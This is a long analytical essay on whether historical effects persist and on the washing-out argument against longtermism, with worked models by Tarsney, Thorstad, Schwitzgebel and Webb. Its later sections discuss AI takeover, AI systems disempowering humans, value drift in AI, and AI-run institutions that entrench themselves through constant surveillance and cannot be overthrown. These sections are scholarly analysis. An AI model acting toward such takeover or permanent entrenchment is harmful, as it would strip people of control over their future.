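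These results don't apply equally to all laws. For policies with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller, because such policies are more likely to pass eventually. Taxes and bills in Congress are easier to bargain over, and defeated ones often return in a weaker form. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped mattering, for example when the technology it regulates has disappeared.

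The 100-year estimate depends on the oldest referendums in the data, and the data don't extend to 200 years. No American state government collapsed during that century, but such a collapse could end many laws at once.

### Which effects researchers find

Published studies are a poor guide to how often effects last, partly because, as Voth notes, few papers report finding nothing. He gives the example of witch-hunting, which could plausibly have shaped attitudes to women for centuries, just as pogroms may have reflected and reinforced antisemitism. He knew of no paper showing that witch-hunting had this effect, and suspects that the link can't be proven. Researchers can also choose from many events and modern outcomes. With 20 of each, there are 400 possible pairs, and about 20 would look significant at the 5% level by chance even if none were related.

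Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 historical events still have a measurable effect today. Researchers test all 1,000, detect 80% of the real effects, and wrongly find an effect in 5% of the other 950. That gives 40 correct discoveries and about 48 false ones. If journals publish all 88 findings but only one in twenty of the null results, about two thirds of the published papers will report a lasting effect, although only 5% of the events had one. The false positive rate may be much higher than 5%. When Conley and Kelly replaced the historical variables with noise, the original methods typically produced a significant result 27% of the time, which would mean more than 250 false discoveries in this example.

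Publication bias also makes it hard to judge broader claims about this literature. Thorstad, who uses it to argue that few actions have large effects on the far future, calls its findings "largely negative", while Voth concludes from his survey that persistence is real. Neither can count unpublished studies. The referendum data are more informative about typical cases because Freitas-Groff chose the policies by how close the vote was, without regard to what happened afterwards.

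Estimates of an effect's size can also mislead, especially over longer periods. Voth describes Gregory Casey and Marc Klemp's argument about studies that use a present-day measure, such as the quality of a country's institutions, in place of its past value. If a difference in institutions has halved since it first affected incomes, each point of difference today represents two points in the past, so the study's estimate of the effect per point will be twice as large as it should be. Correcting for this reduced the main estimate in a famous study of colonial institutions and income by 45%.

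The bombing studies cover about 50 years and the referendum studies about 100. The studies of the slave trades and the German pogroms cover several centuries, but their results are much less certain. One study goes back 3,000 years and finds that places with more advanced technology in 1000 BCE are richer today. Voth finds this puzzling, because technology in 1000 BCE poorly predicts technology in the year 0 or 1500, and in many places the population has changed almost completely. When Conley and Kelly added simple regional trends, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.83. So no study of this kind has a solid result even at a thousand years, where Tarsney's far future begins.

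Comparisons between places can also miss effects that did last. When people move, they take their attitudes with them, so the gap between two towns may close because an attitude has spread to both. An event that changes a whole continent leaves no unaffected region there for comparison. For example, we can't compare today's Europe with one in which Theodosius chose a different creed.

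## The argument that effects wash out over the long run

Longtermists think we should make most of our important choices mainly on the basis of their effects on the far future. They point out that this future could be enormous, since people could survive for another 500 million years or so even if they never leave Earth. People who make the washing-out argument accept this, but deny that our actions affect such a distant future enough to determine those choices. The idea is older than longtermism. Tarsney quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast of more than a few centuries.

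In a 2020 draft of his paper, Tarsney spelled out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Some state of the world would be much better than the alternative, and we can make it noticeably more likely a century from now.
2. The difference we make to its probability shrinks as time passes.
3. It shrinks so quickly that most of our action's expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) lies in the near future, even though more is at stake later.
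4. So near-term effects should mainly determine what we do.

The first step is a concession to longtermists, and few of them would deny the second. They mostly dispute the third step, which compares how fast the difference we make shrinks with how fast the value at stake grows. If the difference halves every century but the value doubles every fifty years, later centuries matter more than earlier ones.

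### Decay, ignorance and cancellation

The expected difference could shrink because the effects themselves decay. A later parliament repeals the reform, or would have passed it anyway.

The expected effect of an action could also shrink over time because our ability to predict the action's effects decays. A reform may change a country for a thousand years in ways nobody can work out. Better forecasting would help with this problem, but it can't make a decaying effect last.

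Good and bad effects could also cancel in expectation. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Either crash could change history, but the driver has no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the long-run effects of driving average out to about zero. He also mentions Rome's sacking of Carthage, which had a major impact on the modern world, but even two thousand years later it is very hard to say whether that impact was good or bad.

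Philosophers differ on which of these three claims they call "washing out." Thorstad uses the term only for cancellation, while Schwitzgebel uses it for all three. A historian who shows that an event still matters after a thousand years has answered the claim about decay but not the other two.

### A benefit that decays at a constant rate

Suppose an action produces a benefit of one unit a year, which decays at a constant rate r. Its total value over a horizon T is

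(1 − exp(−rT))/r

With r = 1/300, the total is 9.8 over 10 years and 289 over 1,000 years, and never exceeds 300. About 95% of it comes in the first 900 years, which is three times the characteristic time. Someone who counts effects over two thousand years and someone who counts them over a billion will put almost the same value on the action, even if they disagree about how much the distant future matters, because hardly any of the benefit comes after the first two thousand.

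That changes if r is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 1/300 and a 1% chance that it is only one in a million.

| Time horizon | Value if r is 1/300 | Value if r is uncertain | Share from the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.8 | 9.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 289 | 296 | 3% |
| 10,000 years | 300 | 397 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 years | 300 | about 6,600 | 96% |
| No limit | 300 | about 10,300 | 97% |

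The unlikely low rate hardly matters over a thousand years, but it accounts for nearly all of the value over a million. Averaging the two rates before using the formula would hide this, because it gives a limit of only 303. If the benefit still exists after ten thousand years, its rate was almost certainly the low one, just as the regimes that survive longest are mostly the stable ones. Tarsney makes the same point about discounting, where the lowest rate we consider possible determines how much the most distant effects count.

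### Tarsney's steady and expanding civilisations

Tarsney tested the washing-out argument on a charity with $1 million to spend. It could pay for public health programmes in poor countries, or for research on preventing pandemics that might end civilisation. For the first option he used an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. If each life saved is worth 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, then $1 million buys 10,000 QALYs, which is the benchmark for the pandemic research.

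The research aims at a target state, in this example that the part of the universe we can reach contains an intelligent civilisation. The grant raises the probability of that state by p at the start of the far future, a thousand years from now. Tarsney deliberately chose a pessimistic p, assuming that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chances by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 in 10^14.

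Two kinds of event can then erase the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant had helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, a new civilisation might take its place, perhaps because another intelligent species evolved on Earth. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. After the first one, it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. Their combined rate is r, so the chance that the grant's success still matters after t years is exp(−rt). As with the parliamentary reform, the difference fades at the sum of two rates. If v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation, the expected value of the grant is

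p × ∫ v(t) exp(−rt) dt

where the integral runs from the start of the far future until the environment can no longer support intelligent life.

In the steady version of the model, civilisation stays on Earth for up to 500 million years and produces 6 billion QALYs a year, about as much as today. The integral then reduces to the formula for a decaying benefit, with the grant worth 0.00012 QALYs a year at the start. The grant beats the benchmark only if r is below 0.000000012 per year, or about 1 in 83 million. Even if nothing ever erased the difference, the research would need 83 million years to match the vitamin supplements.

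In the expanding version, people start settling other stars in a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settlers fill a growing sphere. The threshold for r is much easier to meet, at 0.000135 per year, or about 1 in 7,400, but it is still 25 times lower than the hazard rate of Ciliberti's empires.

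The table gives the value of the research grant as a multiple of the benchmark.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Steady civilisation | Expanding civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | about 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | about 450 billion |

For a steady civilisation, a rate r that is ten times lower makes the grant about ten times as valuable. For an expanding one, it can make the grant 10,000 times as valuable, because the integral of t³ × exp(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. Any constant r above zero eventually outweighs the growth, but an enormous amount of value can accumulate first. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it comes within the next one or two million years. Partly for this reason, Tarsney suggests we should perhaps be longtermists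 on a scale of thousands or millions of years, rather than billions or trillions.

The thresholds also depend heavily on his other inputs. If $1 million reduced the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and a future Earth produced 100 times as much value as today's, the threshold for a steady civilisation would rise to 0.006 per year. Even an ordinary empire's hazard rate would meet that threshold.

### Relying on tiny probabilities

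Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give expansion less than a 1 in 1,000 chance if humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity does expand, he would also give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. Those two possibilities alone make the research worth at least 47 times the benchmark. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that an expanding civilisation would use the energy of stars to run vast numbers of simulated minds with good lives raises the figure to about 160 billion times the benchmark.

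So the research is easily the better choice if one simply maximises expected value, but Tarsney is uneasy about why. The grant has only a 2 in 10^14 chance of affecting the far future at all, and most of its value may depend on several further assumptions that are also unlikely. He says the joint probability could be 1 in 10^18 or less. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of enormous benefits decide what to do. On more optimistic but still reasonable estimates, the probability might be 1 in 100 million or higher. It isn't clear whether even that would be high enough, because philosophers haven't agreed on when a probability is small enough to ignore.

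A critic can also grant that civilisation will last but deny that it will stay good. If civilisations drift between good and bad institutions, the lasting effect of saving one could have an expected value close to zero. Tarsney takes this objection seriously but replies that the good and bad periods are unlikely to balance almost exactly. His reply seems right, because with so much at stake, even a slight tendency towards good outcomes would leave a large expected benefit. But anyone relying on it would still need evidence that the tendency is towards good outcomes.

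### Forecasts that get noisier with time

Tarsney's r doesn't separate the decay of effects from the decay of our ability to predict them. The economist Duncan Webb modelled the second by itself. In his model, a forecast of an action's benefit at time t equals the true benefit plus a random error. The variance of the error, f(t), grows with time. Before seeing any forecast, we expect the action to have no effect on average, and our uncertainty about its true benefit has variance σ². The best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

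D(t) = 1/(1 + f(t)/σ²)

This factor is close to 1 when the error is small and approaches 0 as the error grows. Someone who uses it acts as if they cared less about later generations, even if they care about everyone equally.

One of Webb's examples compares a programme of bed nets, forecast to provide 100 QALYs a year for 70 years, with a long-term project forecast to provide 50 QALYs a year from year 200 to year 1,000. Taken at face value, the forecasts total 7,000 QALYs for the bed nets and 40,000 for the long-term project. If the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to time and reaches σ² after 100 years, the totals fall to about 5,300 and 6,500. If the variance grows ten times as fast, they fall to about 2,100 and 800, and the bed nets become the better choice.

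When a benefit is forecast to last forever, the shape of f(t) matters more than its size. If the variance is proportional to t^β, the benefit's expected value is unlimited when β is 1 or less and finite when β is above 1. For example, if the variance reaches σ² after 100 years and β is 1, a forecast benefit of one unit a year is worth 240 units over a thousand years and 921 over a million. If β is 2, it is worth 147 units over a thousand years and never more than 157.

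The evidence on β comes from *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared predictions about the results of randomised trials with the actual results, over horizons of up to 20 years. The noise in the forecasts grew fairly gradually and roughly in a straight line, which is some reason to doubt that predictability collapses after a few years. But a straight line means that β is 1, on the boundary between the finite and unlimited cases, and the study had limited statistical power to detect a curve. Twenty years of data also cannot show what happens to forecasts over a thousand years.

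A stronger reply is that forecasts don't always get noisier over longer horizons. Webb accepts that his model poorly describes actions that could push the world into a state it would then rarely leave. In such a state, the distant future is about as easy to predict as the near future. If humans die out this century, the human population will be as predictable in the year 3000 as in 2200.

### How many decisions longtermism covers

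Thorstad argues, roughly, that longtermism is right about a few decisions and wrong about most. He asks how often the best option is one whose expected long-run benefits exceed the short-run effects of every alternative.

Thorstad's example of a decision that may qualify is the Space Guard Survey, which has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Suppose the survey is useful for only a century, and an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With 10^13 future lives at stake, the low end of the estimates he cites, he puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved.

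That figure appears to leave out the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact during the century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, even if a warning always prevented extinction. The survey would then be more cost-effective than vitamin A supplements only if the future held more than about 1.4 × 10^14 lives, roughly a million years of births at today's rate. Some estimates of future lives go as high as 10^55, so Thorstad's conclusion may still hold, but it depends on counting benefits over a very long horizon.

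He gives three reasons to think most decisions aren't like this. First, the probability of a long-run effect usually falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If an action's long-run effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty would be below one in a million. He relies partly on studies of how rarely historical events have had lasting effects.

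Second, good and bad effects cancel. When we know almost nothing about an action's long-run effects, Thorstad thinks we should treat good and bad ones as equally likely, and weak evidence should move us only slightly away from that. Predicting overall value is also harder than predicting one quantity. A charity may know roughly how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population size, economic growth and government health spending.

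Third, people don't know about most of their options. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness on certain days would greatly improve the course of history, but a donor choosing between half a dozen charities can't be expected to find them.

The first reason depends on which probability distribution one uses, as Schwitzgebel shows with invented numbers. Suppose a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion happy lives. If every tenfold increase in the number of lives makes the outcome ten times less likely, each size of outcome adds one life to the expected total, which grows without limit. If the chance instead starts at 1 in 10^16 and falls twentyfold with each tenfold increase, the total never exceeds 0.0002 lives. A bell curve falls much faster still, so anyone who assumes one has already almost ruled out enormous effects. Thorstad says he doesn't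 think a bell curve is always the right model.

As Thorstad reports, Hilary Greaves and Tarsney have argued that longtermism could extend even to everyday choices. If preventing extinction is astronomically valuable, the most important effect of buying a cheaper breakfast cereal and donating the savings to that cause could be its effect on the far future. They also suggest that many features of today's world affect the far future and that most choices influence at least one of them.

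Thorstad replies with a dilemma. If the risk of extinction is high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little, because another will probably follow. If the risk is low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. The first half depends on Tarsney's r, since a high rate of later catastrophes makes the benefit fade quickly. The second half is weaker, because astronomers found a cheap way to reduce the asteroid risk even though it was tiny.

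Thorstad's doubts are more persuasive about AI and engineered pandemics, where people have less evidence and their efforts can backfire. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to try to make AI development safer. Thorstad points out that the money may instead have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

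### Schwitzgebel's three arguments about a billion years

Schwitzgebel gives three arguments, each sufficient on its own, for his broader claim that nobody can justifiably expect to improve the world a billion years from now.

His infinite washout argument starts from the possibility that the universe lasts forever and that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects. The expected value of giving $1 million to charity would then be its immediate benefit plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The expected value of burning down a neighbour's house would also be undefined, so nobody could say which action was better. Even if we were 99.9% sure that the universe isn't like this, the remaining 0.1% chance would make the total undefined.

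This argument applies to every action, including those with purely short-term aims, so everyone who calculates expected value needs some way around it. One option is to ignore effects after the heat death of the universe, when usable energy has run out. Schwitzgebel calls this reasonable, but says that anyone who excludes the most distant effects because nobody can predict them may have to accept an earlier cutoff for the same reason. That is fair, though we can't use infinity to decide where the cutoff should be.

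The cluelessness argument is that we can't tell which actions would make the world better in a billion years. To show how easy it is to invent a case for almost anything, Schwitzgebel supposes that humanity will inevitably destroy itself within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet. He values a year on Earth at 1 with humans and other thriving species, 1/100 with the other species alone, and 1/200 after the catastrophe. Over a billion years, dying out peacefully now yields 10 million units, compared with about 5 million for carrying on until the catastrophe, because dolphins and other animals would have a healthier planet.

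He also imagines a nuclear war with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If people survive, they become more careful, which reduces the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is 14.0% with the war and 13.3% without it.

Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend peaceful extinction or nuclear war, and the verdict in each story depends on the time horizon. With his numbers, peaceful extinction is the worse choice over any period shorter than about two million years, and the war lowers humanity's chances over any period shorter than about 5,000 years. Someone could therefore accept both stories and still oppose extinction and nuclear war on every horizon up to about 5,000 years.

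Longtermists can reply that two opposing stories needn't be equally plausible. If an action has a 50.1% chance of saving a trillion lives and a 49.9% chance of losing a trillion, it saves two billion on average. Schwitzgebel recognises this, so he makes the stronger claim that we should treat the good and bad possibilities as exactly balanced or else stop using expected value. It is hard to see why ignorance would justify an exact balance. But anyone who claims to know that the chance is 50.1% rather than 49.9% also needs evidence, and there is very little evidence about effects a billion years from now.

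In the negligibility argument, Schwitzgebel grants that we can guess the right direction but argues that the effect will still be too small to matter. If an action's benefits have a 50% chance of washing out each century, the chance that they last a billion years is 1 in 2^10,000,000. He then assumes a much more generous 1% chance of washing out per million years, but even then only 0.004% of effects would last a billion years.

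The generous case is less damaging to longtermism than it looks. At the same rate, an effect has a 90% chance of lasting ten million years and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred million. Allowing a 1% chance that the true rate is a hundred times lower also raises the chance of lasting a billion years from 0.004% to about 0.9%. Schwitzgebel could reply that the generous case assumes humanity has already survived its most dangerous period and secured good values.

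An earlier version of Schwitzgebel's argument used a horizon of a million years rather than a billion. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply on a philosophy blog, quotes his claim that humanity can't survive that long with a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century, and calls his objections interesting but ultimately unpersuasive. The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays constant, though longtermists usually expect it to fall.

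In the later paper, Schwitzgebel leaves open whether the distant future stops mattering after ten thousand years, a million or ten million. Tarsney's tentative preference for thousands or millions of years is compatible with all three. Much of the two philosophers' apparent disagreement about longtermism disappears once each states a horizon.

### The exception for extinction

Many people who think that most effects wash out make an exception for human extinction. It is the standard example of an absorbing state, one the world never leaves once it enters, because nobody would be left to reverse it. The asteroid survey largely avoids Thorstad's three problems because its aim could last, astronomers can estimate the risk, and people already knew of an affordable way to reduce it. Tarsney also expects efforts to prevent extinction to have a lower r than efforts to reform institutions or values.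 Later generations can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails.

Extinction is a narrower exception to the washing-out argument than it seems. It is permanent, but preventing it makes a difference only while humanity survives, which may not be forever. If humanity escapes a catastrophe and then faces a constant extinction risk of 1/10,000 per year, it gains 10,000 years on average. The loss of civilisation may also be temporary, because another species might build one after humans die out. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that such replacements arise at a rate of no more than one in a million per year. At that upper limit, the universe within our reach would be without a civilisation for a million years on average.

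AI takeover does not fit this exception well. In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on path dependence, raised the objection that a takeover need not end civilisation. AI systems that disempowered humans, or even killed them all, might build a civilisation of their own. Tarsney's target state would then still hold, because the reachable universe would contain an intelligent civilisation. If the takeover is still bad in the long run, it must be because this civilisation is worse than the one humans would have built. So anyone who thinks AI takeover is bad in the long run already accepts that we can predictably affect how good a surviving civilisation is, as well as whether one survives.

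A critic could answer that takeover is bad mainly for the people alive at the time. That is a good enough reason to prevent it, but the critic would be giving up the claim about the long run. Or the critic could say that AI systems would have no experiences, so a civilisation of only AI systems would be worth no more than an empty planet. Takeover would then be equivalent to extinction, but the case against it would depend on an unsettled question about machine consciousness.

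MacAskill's objection seems sound against people who take neither way out, though it doesn't show that smaller improvements last. The difference between human and AI rule could persist while the difference between two constitutions fades. But preventing a takeover, like passing a reform, makes a lasting difference only if both the outcome it produces and the one it prevents would be durable. Suppose an AI regime would never fall, but humans who avoided one takeover would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control each year. Preventing the first takeover would then make a difference for about a thousand years on average. For it to matter over a million years, human control would have to last about that long, which would probably require some form of lock-in.

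## Lock-in: what it means and whether advanced AI makes it feasible

Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world has far fewer likely long-run outcomes. Human extinction is one example. Forethought's 2023 paper gives another, in which groups of settlers leave for space in so many directions that nobody can ever again coordinate all of humanity. If an AGI-run institution could keep its values unchanged for millions of years, creating such an institution would also be lock-in. It would be a counterexample to the view that the effects of every event except extinction eventually fade.

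### Three definitions

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. He defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change".

Whether a regime counts as locked in may depend on who could change it. Suppose a dictator rules the world with an army of loyal AI systems. Nobody else can remove him, and he could abolish the regime but never will. His regime will last as long as one that nobody could change, yet it is unclear whether Ord's definition of lock-in covers it. MacAskill thinks such cases are among the main ones the term should cover.

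Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid the problem by defining lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run. The dictator's rise to power counts as lock-in if the outcome was in doubt beforehand and his regime is very likely to last afterwards, regardless of what he is able to do. They mean the uncertainty of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict chaotic things such as the weather. This observer could therefore find a ruler entirely predictable even if his subjects find him baffling.

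They acknowledge that their definition has a drawback. It treats a dictator who makes his first idea permanent the same as a society that has thought for centuries, stays open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. Most people would consider only the dictator's case a catastrophe.

On a simpler definition, a state is locked in if it will very probably persist. This definition is hard to apply to an economy that alternates forever between boom and bust, because the answer depends on whether the state is described as a boom, which will end, or as the cycle, which will continue. The 2023 definition handles this case better. Suppose that steady growth, stagnation and an endless cycle each have a one in three chance today, and that some event raises the chance of the cycle to 98%. Under the 2023 definition, that event locks in the cycle, even though nobody can say whether the economy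 will be booming in a million years.

Lock-in requires both high predictability and path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The two-state system described earlier is highly predictable but lacks path dependence. After 10,000 years, it is in state B about 99% of the time wherever it starts, so no earlier event locked in that outcome.

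For this reason MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". He regards lock-in as a high degree of this, with no sharp threshold. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we expect the future to be. The last condition excludes Schwitzgebel's example of raising a hand, because its effects may last forever without anyone knowing whether they are good or bad.

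MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future could turn out only well or badly, with equal chances today. If the variance fell by a third, then by 2100 we would be about 79% sure which way it would turn out, which is a big change but still far from certainty.

### The same word on shorter horizons

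Writers also disagree about how long a feature has to last to count as locked in. Forethought's 2023 paper describes global value lock-in as the most worrying type. Under this type of lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to leave that set, and this has to last at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in threats, counts anything that stays stable for centuries or longer as lock-in.

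Chatbot researchers use "lock-in" for much faster processes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result, until a false belief becomes dominant and persistent. Its evidence, which covers only a few years, is that diversity fell suddenly and stayed lower after new versions of GPT came out.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose AI assistant keeps pulling them back towards their past values. In the model, the person's values move towards those that suit current conditions at a rate w, and towards the assistant's picture of them with strength α. The assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, and we ignore social influence and random exploration, the person trails behind by

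lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

An assistant that pulls four times as strongly as it updates makes the lag five times as long. But in the same equations, the person catches up once conditions stop changing. With w and λ both at 5% per step and α at 20%, the characteristic time rises from 20 steps to about 116. So in this simple case, what Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is a longer delay. That delay could do a lot of harm within a lifetime without affecting which values prevail in a million years.

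### Storing values without loss

The 2023 paper first argues that writing preserves too little detail for an institution to apply its founders' values forever. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. With AGI, people could store an entire artificial mind that had studied the founders' views at length, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's brain, and ask it about new cases.

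Digital error correction would protect the stored mind from damage. When a reader asked how much extra storage this would take, Forethought replied with a worked example for a petabyte (a million gigabytes), using a reported computer memory error rate of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of going a billion years without an error.

If a system stores each bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if two copies fail on the same day. That would still leave about two million errors in the petabyte after a billion years. With five copies, three would have to fail on the same day, and the petabyte would have a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.

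Fires and earthquakes can destroy a whole site, so the example stores the data at five sites. Each has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and someone restores any lost data within a day. This gives a 99.96% chance that at least one site has the data at all times over a billion years. The total cost is 25 times that of the original storage.

Longer horizons require few extra sites. Each extra site makes it a thousand times less likely that all sites are lost at once, so six sites are as safe over a trillion years as five are over a billion.

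Calculations need protection too, because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. A computer can perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. If k is the amount of hardware per step, the chance of a wrong result falls roughly as exp(−ck), where c is a constant. Over w operations, the expected number of errors is

w × exp(−ck)

As w grows, k has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of w to keep this number constant. An institution that goes from 10^30 to 10^36 operations, a million times as many, needs about 20% more hardware per step.

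All of this assumes that errors are independent. If a meteor hits a computer, it destroys every copy inside. Suppose some worldwide event has a one in a million chance each year of destroying every site at once. The data then have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many sites there are. Redundancy protects only against local failures, so claims about very long horizons depend on the rare events that strike everywhere.

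### Keeping AI systems loyal to the stored values

The institution also needs AI systems that act on the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive alignment methods. Its AI systems wouldn't need exactly the founders' values. Handovers between human generations are also imperfect, so founders might prefer to hand over once, to a machine that never has to do so again.

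An aligned system might not stay aligned. Error correction can't prevent this, because a system's values could change while every calculation runs correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning could shift its values if they are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. The concepts behind a goal can also shift, so a system built to preserve democracy might gradually understand "democracy" differently.

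The main remedy for drift is to reset systems to a stored original. If each AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of drifting, about 63% will have drifted after a thousand years without resets. If the institution resets every system weekly, only about 1 in 100,000 will have drifted at any given moment, however many centuries pass.

A system that forgets everything each week can't do long projects, so the institution would also need experienced systems. Fresh copies could supervise them, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. MacAskill compares reloading the original to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. For important decisions, the institution could start several copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them vote.

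If an argument kept leading the copies to reject the original values, the institution could refuse to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy, or all technological progress. Forethought's paper notes that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case constantly resetting and testing them could itself be a moral catastrophe. The paper leaves that question aside because unscrupulous people might build such an institution anyway.

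### An institution that nobody can overthrow

The final step assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power. It could keep copies of everything it needs in places around the world, so only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy it.

Ord put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century, or one in a million per year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving these disasters for a million years, but only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them for ten million. The claim about many millions of years therefore holds only if AI systems would be much hardier than people. There is a reasonable case that they would be, since biological pathogens couldn't infect them. Asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly threaten humanity by blocking sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power during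 that time.

Past regimes also fell to coups and strikes, but aligned AI systems could do every essential job, so the institution wouldn't depend on anyone else's cooperation. It could also assign an AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 per person per year. At that price, watching everyone would have cost about seven times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and two decades at that pace would reduce the cost to about $2,400 per person per year.

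Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. In a centralised world, a single hack might do damage everywhere, and extra copies don't prevent that kind of shared failure.

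### From millions of years to trillions

The table sets out how long each part of the argument could hold and how confident its authors are.

| Claim | Time horizon | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can store values without loss | Millions or billions of years | Solid |
| AI systems keep pursuing those values | Until something external stops them | Less certain, but more likely than not |
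| Nobody disrupts a dominant institution | At least millions of years | Solid |
| The whole argument, on Earth | Millions of years | Especially confident |
| The whole argument, in space | Trillions of years | More likely than not, unless aliens interfere |

They add that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year society is possible. This estimate is about whether anyone could build such a society at all, not whether any particular institution would last that long.

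The claims about millions of years and those about trillions describe rather different institutions. An institution that only had to last millions of years could stay on Earth and stagnate. It would meet few new situations, so it could test its AI systems on nearly everything they would face. But the ageing Sun will probably kill all plants and animals in one to two billion years and swallow the Earth in seven to eight billion. An institution that wants to last much longer has to leave Earth, which requires new technology and therefore new learning, the most likely source of drift. If it tries to protect its values by stopping progress too early, it may be unable to leave.

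An institution that spreads into space could meet aliens. According to the models used in the paper, first contact is probably billions of years away. In about 150 billion years, the universe will have expanded so much that nobody could travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled all of its reachable galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again. Most of the danger from aliens therefore comes well before a trillion years have passed.

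Unknown physics is harder to rule out. Even if nothing in the universe's 13 billion years would have destroyed such an institution everywhere, the rule of three would still allow such an event as often as once every 4.3 billion years. This record is even weaker evidence because some of these events would have left nobody to notice them. Standard cosmology doesn't predict any, but people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years.

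### Feasible does not mean likely

Everything in the table is about what people could build. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its own founders could never change. They also don't claim that such an institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since the right kind of AI could take longer to develop.

A reader of Forethought's paper objected that knowing whether lock-in is feasible is less informative than knowing how much value would be lost in achieving it. If the only way to achieve lock-in destroys 99% of the future's potential value, that loss is the more important fact. This is a good objection, especially to the claim about millions of years, which is strongest for an institution that gives up progress. Few people would deliberately give up progress, though a frightened dictator might.

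An institution can also be stable in some respects and open to change in others. A constitution could withstand every coup but still let citizens amend it by voting. Protecting it would take much the same techniques as protecting a constitution that could never be amended, so evidence that people want stability isn't necessarily evidence that they want to freeze their values.

### Correct data and mistaken interpretation

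Error correction protects stored data but not their interpretation. The same reader imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising happiness. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. The civilisation then begins to build the wrong kind of mind, even though every stored bit is still correct.

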